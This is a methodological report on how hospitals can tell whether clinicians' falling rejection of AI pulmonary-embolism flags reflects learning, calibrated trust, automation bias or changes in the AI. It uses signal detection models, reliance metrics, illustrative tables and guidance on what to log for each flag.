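# Separating learning from automation bias when clinicians reject fewer AI flags after deployment

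## What a falling rejection rate could mean

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to search medical images for signs of disease. When the AI detects a finding, such as a blood clot, it raises a flag, and a clinician examines the images to decide whether the finding is really there. If the clinician decides it is not, they reject the flag, which is also called an override. The rejection rate is the share of flags that clinicians reject in a given period. Hospitals can compute it from ordinary records, and it can fall a long way in the first years after an AI system is deployed. It may fall because clinicians have learned something, because they have stopped checking, or because the AI or the patients changed while the clinicians worked much as before.

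### A fall from 30% to 12%

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) documented a steep fall of this kind in the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism (PE), a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. The study covered 117,063 CT scans ordered for suspected PE between 2012 and 2024 at eight sites of a large academic health system in the United States, where 389 radiologists signed the reports. The sites adopted the AI on different dates from 2019 onwards, and a little under half of the scans come from before its arrival. For these scans, the patient receives a dye that makes the blood vessels appear bright white, and the radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for a dark gap where a clot blocks the flow.

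The AI gives a yes-or-no answer for each scan. If it detects a PE, the software moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. If it detects nothing, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey marker. The AI flagged 10.7% of the scans with available predictions, or roughly 5,700, and radiologists rejected about 940 of those flags.

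Radiologists rejected 30% of flags in the first year and 12% by the second (the body of the paper also gives "around 13%"), after which the rate roughly levelled off. Disagreement in the other direction, where the radiologist diagnosed a PE that the AI had not flagged, stayed at 2–3% throughout.

Over-reliance on automation produces errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the automation is silent. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces the distinction to research from the 1990s. If radiologists had come to defer to the AI in everything, they should also have diagnosed fewer clots on unflagged scans. A drop proportional to the fall in the rejection rate would have taken the rate of these diagnoses from 2–3% to about 1%, but it stayed flat. A bias confined to flagged scans is still quite possible,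 because an orange alert with a heat map gives radiologists much more to defer to than a grey marker does.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have not yet established why the rejection rate fell. Radiologists may have seen what happened to flagged patients and adjusted their trust to the AI's demonstrated accuracy, which the researchers count as learning. Radiologists may also have developed automation bias, relying on the AI too much and examining the images less critically. Institutional incentives may have contributed too, since hospitals worried about missed diagnoses and liability give radiologists reasons to agree with a flag whether or not they trust it. The researchers plan to investigate the cause using the staggered adoption dates and the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists.

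### True flags, false flags and two kinds of rejection

A flag is true if the patient has the clot and false if not. False flags often have a recognisable source. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* (Abed, Hergan and colleagues, 2025), a study at University Hospital Salzburg, found that the AI's most common errors were mistaking lymphatic tissue or the fork of a blood vessel for a clot.

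The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are true. At a PPV of 80%, 20 of every 100 flags are false. PPV depends on the patients as well as the software. Where clots are rare, most scans contain none, and any flag on those scans is false, so even a sensitive system can have a low PPV. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a review of AI for clots in cancer patients, reports that on routine cancer scans, where nobody suspects a clot beforehand, the AI finds about 97% of the clots present but has a low PPV. Lymph nodes and blurring from movement cause most of the false flags.

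The correct rejection rate is the share of false flags that clinicians reject. The wrong rejection rate is the share of true flags that they reject, each of which means a missed clot. Ideally the first would be 100% and the second zero. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described this goal to Knowable Magazine as having radiologists accept the AI whenever it is right and dismiss it whenever it is wrong.

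Clinicians can reject most of an AI's false flags while missing few real findings. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a test at three centres, the AI alone produced 36 false positives, while radiologists working with it produced 5. They must have rejected at least 31 of the 36 false flags, or at least 86%. They also missed 2 clots with the AI, compared with 17 without it.

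The overall rejection rate combines the two kinds of decision. The table gives invented figures for two hospitals, each with 100 flags in its first year and 100 in a later year. At both hospitals, rejections fall from 30 to 12.

| | Hospital A, first year | Hospital A, later | Hospital B, first year | Hospital B, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flags | 88 | 88 | 72 | 72 |
| False flags | 12 | 12 | 28 | 28 |
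| Correct rejections | 10 | 10 | 26 | 8 |
| Wrong rejections (missed clots) | 20 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| False flags accepted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| All rejections | 30 | 12 | 30 | 12 |

Hospital A correctly diagnoses 18 more patients whom it would previously have missed, while hospital B diagnoses 18 more patients with a clot they do not have.

Missing a pulmonary embolism (PE) and diagnosing one that isn't there can both harm patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a death rate above 30% for untreated PE and below 10% with appropriate treatment. But the blood thinners used to treat PE can cause bleeding, and a patient without a clot takes that risk without any benefit. If the AI kept flagging about 10.7% of scans, a drop of 18 percentage points in the rejection rate would change the diagnosis for about 2 in every 100 patients scanned. At the 1,200 to 1,600 scans a month that the health system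 reached in 2020–2022, that is about 23 to 31 patients a month.

Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reported on a review of 32,501 scans at Northwell Health, another US health system. Thoracic radiologists re-examined every case in which the AI and the original radiologist had disagreed. They agreed with 85.6% of the original radiologists' rejections of AI flags, so about one rejection in seven was a missed clot. The first-year mix at hospital B is close to that proportion. It would be rash to apply the figure to the PE study, though, because radiologists who reject 30% of flags may be rejecting many true ones that a more accepting group would accept.

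Patient outcomes in the PE study also do not show whether rejections fell because of learning or automation bias. Death rates were reportedly roughly unchanged after the AI arrived, and radiologists diagnosed PE in 10.1% of scans before it and 10.3% after. Those comparisons are between the years before the AI and all the years with it, but rejections fell during the years with it.

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* counts a fall in overrides from 87.64% to 33.29% as a substantial improvement in alignment between clinicians and the AI. The two did agree more often, but a lower rejection rate isn't good news in itself, because they can agree on a wrong diagnosis.

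### The rival explanations

**Better image reading.** Skill is how well a clinician's own reading tells true flags from false ones. Suppose a radiologist at first dismisses a flag on a small clot in an outer branch of the lung arteries as a flaw in the image. After a year of examining such spots under the heat map, the radiologist recognises the next one as a clot. Abed and colleagues suggest that an AI can serve as a teaching tool in this way, especially when it picks up a PE that the reader has missed. A more skilled reader should also find it easier to tell a lymph node from a clot. But AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns of deskilling, in which a radiologist who works with AI gradually loses proficiency or confidence in reading without it. Such a reader might also reject fewer flags, because they can't find grounds to object.

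**Calibrated trust** could lower the rejection rate even if the clinician reads scans no better than before, because the clinician has a better idea of how far to rely on a flag. Trust is calibrated when readiness to accept flags matches the AI's accuracy and the consequences of each kind of error. In the first month, a radiologist who cannot decide whether a flagged faint grey area is a clot might report it as clear. A year later, having seen further evidence confirm most flags of that sort, the same radiologist reports a clot.

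Many radiologists probably start out trusting AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions less weight than they should have. If the radiologists in the PE study began the same way, their initial 30% rejection rate was too high and part of the fall was a correction. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand, all with four years' experience of AI for chest X-rays, and 10 AI experts. Most thought that too little trust was more common in practice than too much. The radiologists also said they trusted the AI selectively. They had learned through use where it tends to go wrong, and they rechecked those findings more carefully.

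Better reading and calibrated trust are both called learning, but they have different effects. A reader who becomes more skilled makes fewer wrong rejections without giving up correct ones, and should keep that advantage when the AI is switched off. A reader who has only come to trust the AI more will accept more of the doubtful flags, including some false ones, so wrong rejections fall but correct rejections probably fall too. This can still be worthwhile if the AI is accurate and a missed clot does more harm than an unnecessary course of treatment. Selective trust reduces the loss of correct rejections, because a reader who knows that the AI confuses lymph nodes with clots can keep rejecting those flags. Whether trust is general or selective, its benefit depends on having the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe this kind of learning, in which radiologists watch outcomes and adjust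 their trust.

**Automation bias.** A clinician with automation bias accepts AI output more readily than its accuracy and the clinician's own evidence justify. For example, a radiologist looks at a flagged spot, sees what appears to be a lymph node, and reports a clot anyway because the AI marked one. A radiologist interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong described doctors who are afraid to argue with the AI and "accept it even when it's wrong". In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, one participant had noticed that some reviewers tend to "just buy the AI's decision". Experience only partly protects against this bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly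 when a supposed AI suggested the right category, but only about 46% when it suggested a wrong one.

Automation bias is hard to separate from calibrated trust because both lead clinicians to accept more flags, including more false ones. They differ in whether the added acceptance is justified, which nobody can judge without knowing how often the flags are true and how much harm each error does.

With **habituation**, a clinician who has seen many flags may start to handle them by routine and examine each one less. Near the end of a night shift, for example, a radiologist might glance at the orange alert and the preview image, agree, and sign the report without following the vessel through the neighbouring images. This differs from automation bias because the clinician has hardly looked and so has no contrary evidence to overrule. AHRQ describes a closely related phenomenon called automation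 complacency, in which people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones, and so may miss the few errors that occur.

Clinicians may also get into the habit of dismissing alerts when most are false, which would raise the rejection rate. The radiologists surveyed in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* had some reason to do so, since 22 of 65 agreed that the time they spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits of the tool, which is used to detect bleeding in the skull. Of the two habits, only accepting flags could explain the fall in the PE study.

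Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, likewise treat automation bias, alert fatigue and calibrated reliance as separate ways behaviour can change with repeated use. But they use "habituation effect" more broadly, to mean the effect of earlier exposure to the AI on outcomes, whatever the psychological cause. "Exposure effect" is a safer name for a change in decisions that comes from repeated use, because it doesn't imply a particular psychological cause.

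**The rejection rate can fall because something other than the clinician changed.** A software update might stop the AI from mistakenly flagging lymph nodes. Radiologists would then reject fewer flags because fewer would be wrong, even if they read scans just as before. New patients or new staff can also shift the rate. The institutional incentives in the PE study also originate outside the clinician, since a hospital can discourage contradicting the AI without changing anyone's skill or opinion of it.

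Such changes can coincide with growing trust, as they did in Salzburg. Abed and colleagues surveyed the radiologists there twice, six months apart, and the share who felt more secure in their reporting because of the AI rose from about 46% to 78%. Over the same months, staff left and joined, and the AI's measured sensitivity (the share of clots it finds) rose from 84.6% to 90.9% and its specificity (the share of clot-free scans it leaves unflagged) from 94.3% to 96.7%. Only 9 radiologists answered the second survey, against 24 for the first, and each accuracy check covered a few dozen scans, so any of these increases might be partly due to chance. In the PE study, too, the patients, the radiologists and the interface all changed over the years.

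More than one explanation can be true at once, even within a single department. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output, and gave reasons when they changed a rating. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while roughly as many trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The two groups would look identical in the hospital's records.

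### The order of work

An auditor can test these explanations in an order that runs roughly from desk work to experiment. The first step is to split the rejection rate into correct and wrong rejections and work out which combinations could have produced the fall. The auditor can then check the records of what each flag showed, who read it and which version of the AI raised it, because a change in the software or the patients may account for much of the drop without any change in how clinicians judge flags. After that, the auditor can compare sites and clinicians by the time since the AI went live at each site. Including hospitals that started in different years helps to separate the effect of using the AI from events that affected all of them in the same year.

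None of this shows which flags were true. To measure the split, the auditor needs a reference standard, meaning an independent judgement or later evidence about whether the patient had a clot. Logs of how clinicians open and examine flags may show whether they have begun to handle them by routine. Tests with deliberately wrong flags give evidence about automation bias, and tests with the AI switched off give evidence about skill. Randomising when clinicians start and stop seeing flags gives the most direct evidence on whether repeated use of the AI caused the change, but it comes last because it is the hardest for a hospital to do and needs advance planning.

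## Splitting the rejection rate into right and wrong rejections

The rejection rate combines correct and wrong rejections, so the auditor starts by writing it as a sum of the two.

Let R be the rejection rate, w the wrong rejection rate and c the correct rejection rate. Out of 1,000 flags, 1,000 × PPV are true, and clinicians reject a share w of them. The other 1,000 × (1 − PPV) are false, and clinicians reject a share c of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by 1,000 gives

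R = PPV × w + (1 − PPV) × c

The hospital at first knows only R, which is not enough to work out the other three quantities. Knowing the PPV still leaves two unknowns. With a PPV of 90% and a rejection rate of 12%, the equation becomes c = 1.2 − 9w. The wrong rejection rate, w, must then lie between 2.2% and 13.3%, but the correct rejection rate, c, could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Only 100 of every 1,000 flags are false, so clinicians could reject all of the false flags and 20 true ones, or none of the false flags and 120 true ones, and the rejection rate would be 12% in both cases.

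### Three ways to fall from 300 rejections to 120

In each invented case below, the rejection rate falls from 30% to 12%, as in the PE study. Each row covers 1,000 flags. Errors are true flags rejected plus false flags accepted.

| | True flags | False flags | True flags rejected | False flags rejected | False flags accepted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, first year | 900 | 100 | 210 | 90 | 10 | 220 |
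| Learning, later | 900 | 100 | 30 | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| Over-trust, first year | 900 | 100 | 210 | 90 | 10 | 220 |
| Over-trust, later | 900 | 100 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 160 |
| Better AI, first year | 700 | 300 | 30 | 270 | 30 | 60 |
| Better AI, later | 910 | 90 | 39 | 81 | 9 | 48 |

In the learning case, which resembles hospital A, the wrong rejection rate falls from 23% to 3%, while the correct rejection rate stays at 90%.

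The over-trusting clinicians start from the same baseline, but their correct rejection rate falls from 90% to 30%, so the false flags they accept rise from 10 to 70. They also miss 120 fewer clots, which reduces their total errors from 220 to 160. An auditor who counted only missed clots, or only total errors, would record an improvement.

In the last case, clinicians reject 4.3% of true flags and 90% of false ones in both periods, and the overall rejection rate falls only because fewer of the AI's flags are false. Real clinicians' rates might change too. If a software update removes the obvious false flags, the remaining ones are harder to recognise, and the correct rejection rate can fall without anyone becoming careless. PPV drifts in practice, so the auditor should not assume that it stayed constant.

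Habituation can produce almost the same figures as over-trust. Suppose clinicians start to accept 60% of flags without examining them and treat the other 40% as before. Starting from the same first-year figures, they would reject 84 true flags and 36 false ones, again 120 in total. The over-trusting clinicians reject 90 and 30. An auditor could not tell these patterns apart with any realistic sample of flags, so even with a perfect split into right and wrong rejections, the auditor also needs evidence of how clinicians handled each flag.

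### What the PPV can settle without checking each rejection

An auditor who knows roughly what share of flags are false can sometimes prove that clinicians accepted false flags, without finding out which ones. Clinicians cannot reject more false flags than they reject flags in total. If R is smaller than the share of false flags, some false flags must have got through:

false flags accepted, as a share of all flags ≥ (1 − PPV) − R

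When 16% of flags were false and clinicians rejected 12% of all flags, they accepted between 40 and 160 false flags per 1,000 flags. The number is 40 if every rejection was correct and 160 if every rejection was wrong.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument with a small example. When an AI makes ten recommendations and three are wrong, a person who overrides fewer than three must have accepted at least one wrong one, and a person who overrides more than three must have rejected at least one that was right. By the same reasoning, if 16% of flags are false and clinicians reject 30%, at least 140 of the 300 rejections per 1,000 flags are missed findings.

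Clinicians whose rejection rate is more than twice the share of flags that are false must make more errors than if they accepted every flag, because their wrong rejections outnumber all the false flags they could have caught. At a PPV of 90%, 10% of flags are false, so this happens at any rejection rate above 20%. The first-year clinicians in the learning and over-trust cases are well above that rate.

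When the rejection rate falls from 30% to 12%, the number of missed clots per 1,000 flags must also fall if less than 18% of the first year's flags were false. Per 1,000 flags, clinicians wrongly rejected at least 300 minus the number of false flags in the first year, and at most 120 later. With 100 false flags in the first year, missed clots fell by at least 80, whatever the cause. A fall in missed clots is therefore not evidence against automation bias when the first-year PPV was above 82%.

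The split depends on having the right PPV, and published averages are a poor substitute for a local figure. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for AI on this type of scan. If clots were present in about 10.2% of their scans, the rate at which radiologists diagnosed them, an AI of average accuracy would raise about 90 true flags and 126 false ones per 1,000 scans, or 216 in all. The AI in the PE study raised about 107, so its PPV must have been quite different from the 42% that the averages imply.

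A small local sample can also mislead. If experts check 200 flags and find 16% false, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 22%. If the true figure is 12%, a rejection rate of 12% does not prove that clinicians accepted any false flags. The bound also cannot detect the over-trust case, where clinicians reject 12% of flags and only 10% are false. Even when the bound does prove that clinicians accepted false flags, they may still have been right to accept them on the evidence they had.

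### Skill and the cut-off

*Signal detection theory* is a standard model of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence. It separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how much evidence they require before acting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends it for studying AI-assisted decisions because the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can hide a change in how much evidence people require.

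Suppose a radiologist who examines a flagged spot forms a single impression of how much it looks like a clot. The strength of this impression follows a bell curve across false flags, and a second bell curve of the same width, centred on a stronger impression, across true flags. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d-prime"). The radiologist accepts a flag if the impression is stronger than some cut-off, k, and rejects it otherwise.

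In this model, d' stands for skill and k for trust. A more skilled reader has curves that overlap less. A more trusting reader accepts flags on weaker evidence, which moves the cut-off to the left. If k is measured from the centre of the false-flag curve, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x, then

c = Φ(k) and w = Φ(k − d')

Moving the cut-off to the left always lowers both rates, whether or not the greater trust is deserved.

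An auditor who has both rates can work backwards to d'. The formula, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) states for the equal-width case, is

d' = z(share of true flags accepted) − z(share of false flags accepted)

where z is the inverse of Φ. (The literature usually writes the cut-off as c and measures it from the midpoint between the curves.) In the first year of the learning and over-trust cases, clinicians accept 77% of true flags and 10% of false ones, so d' is about 2.0. The clinicians who learn reach 3.1. The over-trusting ones drop to 0.8.

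So the over-trusting clinicians have done more than lower their cut-off for accepting flags. If they had only done that and kept a d' of 2.0, they would have reached 120 rejections by rejecting about 53 true flags and 67 false ones, making 86 errors instead of 160. Their final decisions have become less closely tied to whether the clot is there, as one would expect if the AI's answer were displacing their own reading of the images.

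d' can also fall because clinicians accept flags without examining them, because they have lost skill, or because the remaining false flags are harder to recognize. Clinicians make these decisions with the AI's answer on the screen, so d' measures how well they tell correct flags from false ones in practice. They might do better if they relied on their own reading.

Pooling clinicians also distorts d'. If two radiologists both have a d' of 2, but one has a cut-off at 0 and the other at 2, the first rejects 50% of false flags and 2% of true ones, while the second rejects 98% of false flags and 50% of true ones. Averaging their rates gives an apparent d' of only 1.3. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that some radiologists in the PE study reject half of the AI's flags and others almost none, so a d' computed from the department's totals would probably understate what most individuals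 can do. If the radiologists' cut-offs drift apart or converge over the years, the pooled d' will change even if nobody's skill does.

### Where the cut-off should be

A sensible reader accepts a flag when the expected harm of rejecting it is greater than the expected harm of accepting it. With two bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off is

k = d'/2 + (1/d') × ln[ (1 − PPV)/PPV × (cost of accepting a false flag)/(cost of rejecting a true flag) ]

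The cut-off should move left when more of the flags are true and when a missed clot does more harm. Where the reader sets it depends on the PPV they believe, which may be far from the real one. People are bad at estimating PPV. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes the well-known example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used where 1% of women have cancer. Only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer, but physicians asked for this figure often give the sensitivity instead.

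Suppose a radiologist has a d' of 2 and considers the two errors equally harmful. The AI's PPV is 90%, but the radiologist initially believes it is 50%. The formula puts the cut-off at 1, so the radiologist rejects 84% of false flags and 16% of true ones, or 23% of all flags. After following up enough cases, the radiologist learns the real PPV and lowers the cut-off to −0.1. The rejection rate falls to 6%, and the correct rejection rate falls from 84% to 46%.

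For every 1,000 flags, the radiologist now accepts 38 more false ones but misses 127 fewer clots, so total errors have dropped from about 159 to 70. The fall in correct rejections looks like automation bias only when seen in isolation. Nobody with the same skill could do better without knowing more about each patient.

The verdict changes if the two errors are not equally harmful. The table repeats the example with a missed clot three times as harmful as an unnecessary diagnosis, and with the reverse.

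| More harmful error | Believed PPV | Flags rejected | False flags rejected (c) | Missed clots per 1,000 flags | False flags accepted per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 23% | 84% | 143 | 16 |
| Neither | 90% | 6% | 46% | 16 | 54 |
| Missed clot | 50% | 12% | 67% | 55 | 33 |
| Missed clot | 90% | 3% | 26% | 4 | 74 |
| Unnecessary diagnosis | 50% | 39% | 94% | 293 | 6 |
| Unnecessary diagnosis | 90% | 12% | 67% | 55 | 33 |

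A correct rejection rate of 46% is best when the two errors are equally bad. It is too low if an unnecessary diagnosis is worse, and too high if a missed clot is worse. So a fall in c alone cannot prove bias. The auditor has to show either that the cut-off has passed the best one for the hospital's stated trade-off between the two errors, or that clinicians now give less weight to their own evidence, which would lower d'. The first test is possible only if the hospital has said how many unnecessary diagnoses it would accept to catch one more clot.

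The third and last rows of the table show the same decisions from two different radiologists. One fears missed clots and underestimates the AI, while the other worries about unnecessary treatment and knows the AI's accuracy. Their decisions match because the formula depends only on the product of two things: the radiologist's belief about the AI's accuracy and the relative weight they give to each type of error. Pressure from a hospital worried about liability would therefore move the cut-off in the same way as growing trust in the AI, and the auditor cannot tell the two apart from decisions alone.

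By the same reasoning, clinicians may still trust the AI too little after their rejection rate falls from 30% to 12%. If they had a d' of 2.0, weighed both kinds of error equally and changed only their cut-off, they behaved as if their estimate of the PPV had risen from about 36% to 75%, which is still below the actual PPV of 90%.

Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, fitted a model of this general kind to data on Danish general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics for suspected urinary infections before the laboratory result came back. The laboratory results later showed who had a bacterial infection, whatever the doctor had decided. Doctors varied widely in diagnostic skill. They also varied in how they weighed the harm that one prescription does by encouraging antibiotic resistance against the harm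 of leaving one patient sick. On average, they treated the first harm as 0.56 times the second.

Ribers and Ullrich then simulated two policies that each cut prescriptions by 25.4%. Giving doctors a computer's prediction for each patient reduced unnecessary prescriptions by 44.4% and the number of infections treated by 13.2%. Making doctors care more about resistance, with no new information, reduced unnecessary prescriptions by 33.4% and the number of infections treated by 20.0%. Someone who saw only the total number of prescriptions could not have told whether doctors had gained information or changed their priorities.

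Both kinds of error varied with doctors' trust in the AI in one study. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) asked doctors to diagnose written cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI, and to rate their trust after each case. When their first answer differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. A shift in the doctors' cut-off for accepting advice would produce this pattern. But the doctors learned the right answer after every case, which radiologists rarely do, so they had far better feedback for adjusting their trust.

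### How published measures of reliance compare

Researchers outside medicine have mostly studied this problem as *appropriate reliance*, which means following an AI when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure it. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of final decisions. Some used the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's, which for flags is 1 − R. Thirteen measured over-reliance (accepting wrong advice), but only eight measured under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

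In this report's notation, the over-reliance rate is 1 − c and the under-reliance rate is w. Both are useful, and an auditor should report them together, but a rise in over-reliance does not by itself show bias. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, that includes accepting incorrect outputs. By that definition, a radiologist over-relies by accepting a false flag that looked exactly like a clot, even if nine in ten flags that look that way are true.

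Accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it can rise while clinicians get worse at catching the AI's errors. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who accept half the recommendations of an AI that is right 70% of the time, and who make the right decision half the time. One change to the system makes them accept 30% of recommendations, all of them correct. Another makes them accept 90%, including all the wrong ones. Both changes raise accuracy to 60%.

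A combined score of appropriate reliance can also hide whether people have become better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. That difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the explanations helped people recognise bad advice.

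Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, Q, to separate how much people rely on an AI from how well they do it. Q runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate to 1 for the best. When clinicians reject at least as many flags as are false, Q equals the correct rejection rate. When they reject fewer, it equals the share of rejections that are correct, which Iversen reported as 85.6% at Northwell. If rejections fall below the number of false flags partway through an audit, Q starts measuring the second quantity instead of the first, so a change in Q no longer has the same meaning.

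The table shows these measures for the radiologist with a d' of 2 and equal costs, before and after learning that the PPV is 90%.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with flags (1 − R) | 77% | 94% |
| Accuracy on flagged scans | 84% | 93% |
| Under-reliance (w) | 16% | 2% |
| Over-reliance (1 − c) | 16% | 54% |
| Q | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Over-reliance and Q both get worse, although the radiologist has made the best possible use of the new knowledge.

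Ten of the 22 experiments used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both compare the person's answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which the person kept their answer. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes, those cases do not clearly show whether the person relied on the AI.

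This improves on the simpler rates because it separates a radiologist who accepted a flag after overruling a contrary reading from one who saw the clot independently. But no one can score 100% on both measures without telling every true flag from every false one. Suppose the same radiologist first reads the scans without the AI, using the earlier cut-off of 1, and then sees the flags and applies the better cut-off. RAIR is 89%, because the radiologist correctly changes 127 of 143 mistaken readings. RSR is only 55%, because the radiologist also gives up 38 of 84 correct readings. Someone who saw only the RSR would conclude that the radiologist seriously over-relies on the AI.

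Hospitals also rarely have the data. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI becomes involved, and that asking for one may make people cling to their first answer. For some data sets, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids the need for first judgements by comparing the decisions of people who saw the AI's advice with those of a separate group who did not. It uses the difference to estimate how often people accepted advice they would otherwise have disagreed with. Even where first readings exist, the baseline may shift, because von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated use of an AI could influence the judgements people made before seeing its advice. A radiologist who has learned to recognise small clots will make fewer wrong first readings, but RAIR excludes the cases they now read correctly, so it doesn't measure this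 improvement.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) come closest to the test an auditor needs in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They object that the standard "accept it if it's right, reject it if it's wrong" mixes up what people believe about the AI's accuracy with how well they judge individual cases. Instead, they measure how far people fall short of an ideal decision-maker with the same information and payoffs. They divide this shortfall into a *reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and a *discrimination loss*, from following it in the wrong cases.

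Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions.

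The over-trust case divides in a similar way. With a d' of 2.0 and both kinds of error weighted equally, the best a clinician can do is about 70 errors per 1,000 flags, which requires rejecting 6% of them. A clinician with the same d' who has to reject 12% makes about 86. The over-trusting clinicians also reject 12% but make 160 errors, 90 more than the minimum. Of those 90, 16 come from rejecting too many flags and 74 from rejecting the wrong ones. By Guo and colleagues' definition, they *under*-rely on the AI, even though they accept 70% of its false flags.

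This framework requires a first reading by the clinician, the truth about each case and an agreed weight for each error. It also doesn't show why discrimination has fallen, since clinicians who defer to the AI, no longer look or have lost skill can all misjudge which flags to reject. Few experiments have examined how any of these measures change as people gain experience. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance in one-off interactions, and 20 of the 22 they reviewed used novices.

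## Recording each flag and checking what else changed

To use any of these measures, the auditor has to match each flag to the clinician's decision about it, and hospitals often store the two in separate systems. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues got the AI's predictions from its developer and the diagnoses from the hospitals' health records. They then had to match 889 combinations of names and identifiers to 843 radiologists. A hospital that plans the audit before the AI goes live can avoid much of this work and record details that nobody could reconstruct later.

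### What to store for each flag

Most AI systems of this kind compute a score for each scan and raise a flag if the score exceeds a threshold. The hospital should store the raw score as well as whether the system raised a flag.

| What to store | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| AI version, threshold and raw score | To see whether the AI changed, and how close each flag was to the threshold |
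| When the flag appeared, and to whom | To know whether the clinician could have seen it before deciding |
| When the clinician opened the case and signed the report | To put the flag and the decision in order |
| Preliminary and final reader, with each one's decision | To separate a trainee's response from a supervisor's |
| Full text of the report | To extract the diagnosis again if the method changes |
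| Site, patient setting and scanner | To compare like with like |

The hospital needs the same record for scans that the AI left unflagged or failed to process. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) propose a similar minimum record in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*. They distinguish whether the AI was running from whether a particular person saw its output, two things hospitals can easily confuse. They have not tested the scheme in practice, and two of them work for a company that develops diagnostic software.

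Records also have to be kept until the audit. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried out monitoring software at two UK NHS trusts. At one trust, they could not analyse the AI's outputs because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days.

### What counts as a rejection

The signed report is usually the best evidence of the final decision, since treatment depends on it. Clicks are easier to count but less reliable. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms it developed itself. For four of them, radiologists can click to accept, rework or reject the output, but they can also use a result without clicking. Clicks on another result jumped one week because a new user was responding to output they didn't need.

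Voluntary feedback may cover very few cases. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33 radiologists in Moscow gave 8,406 "agree" or "disagree" responses. The AI processed about 593,000 mammograms during the project, so the responses covered roughly 1.4% of them.

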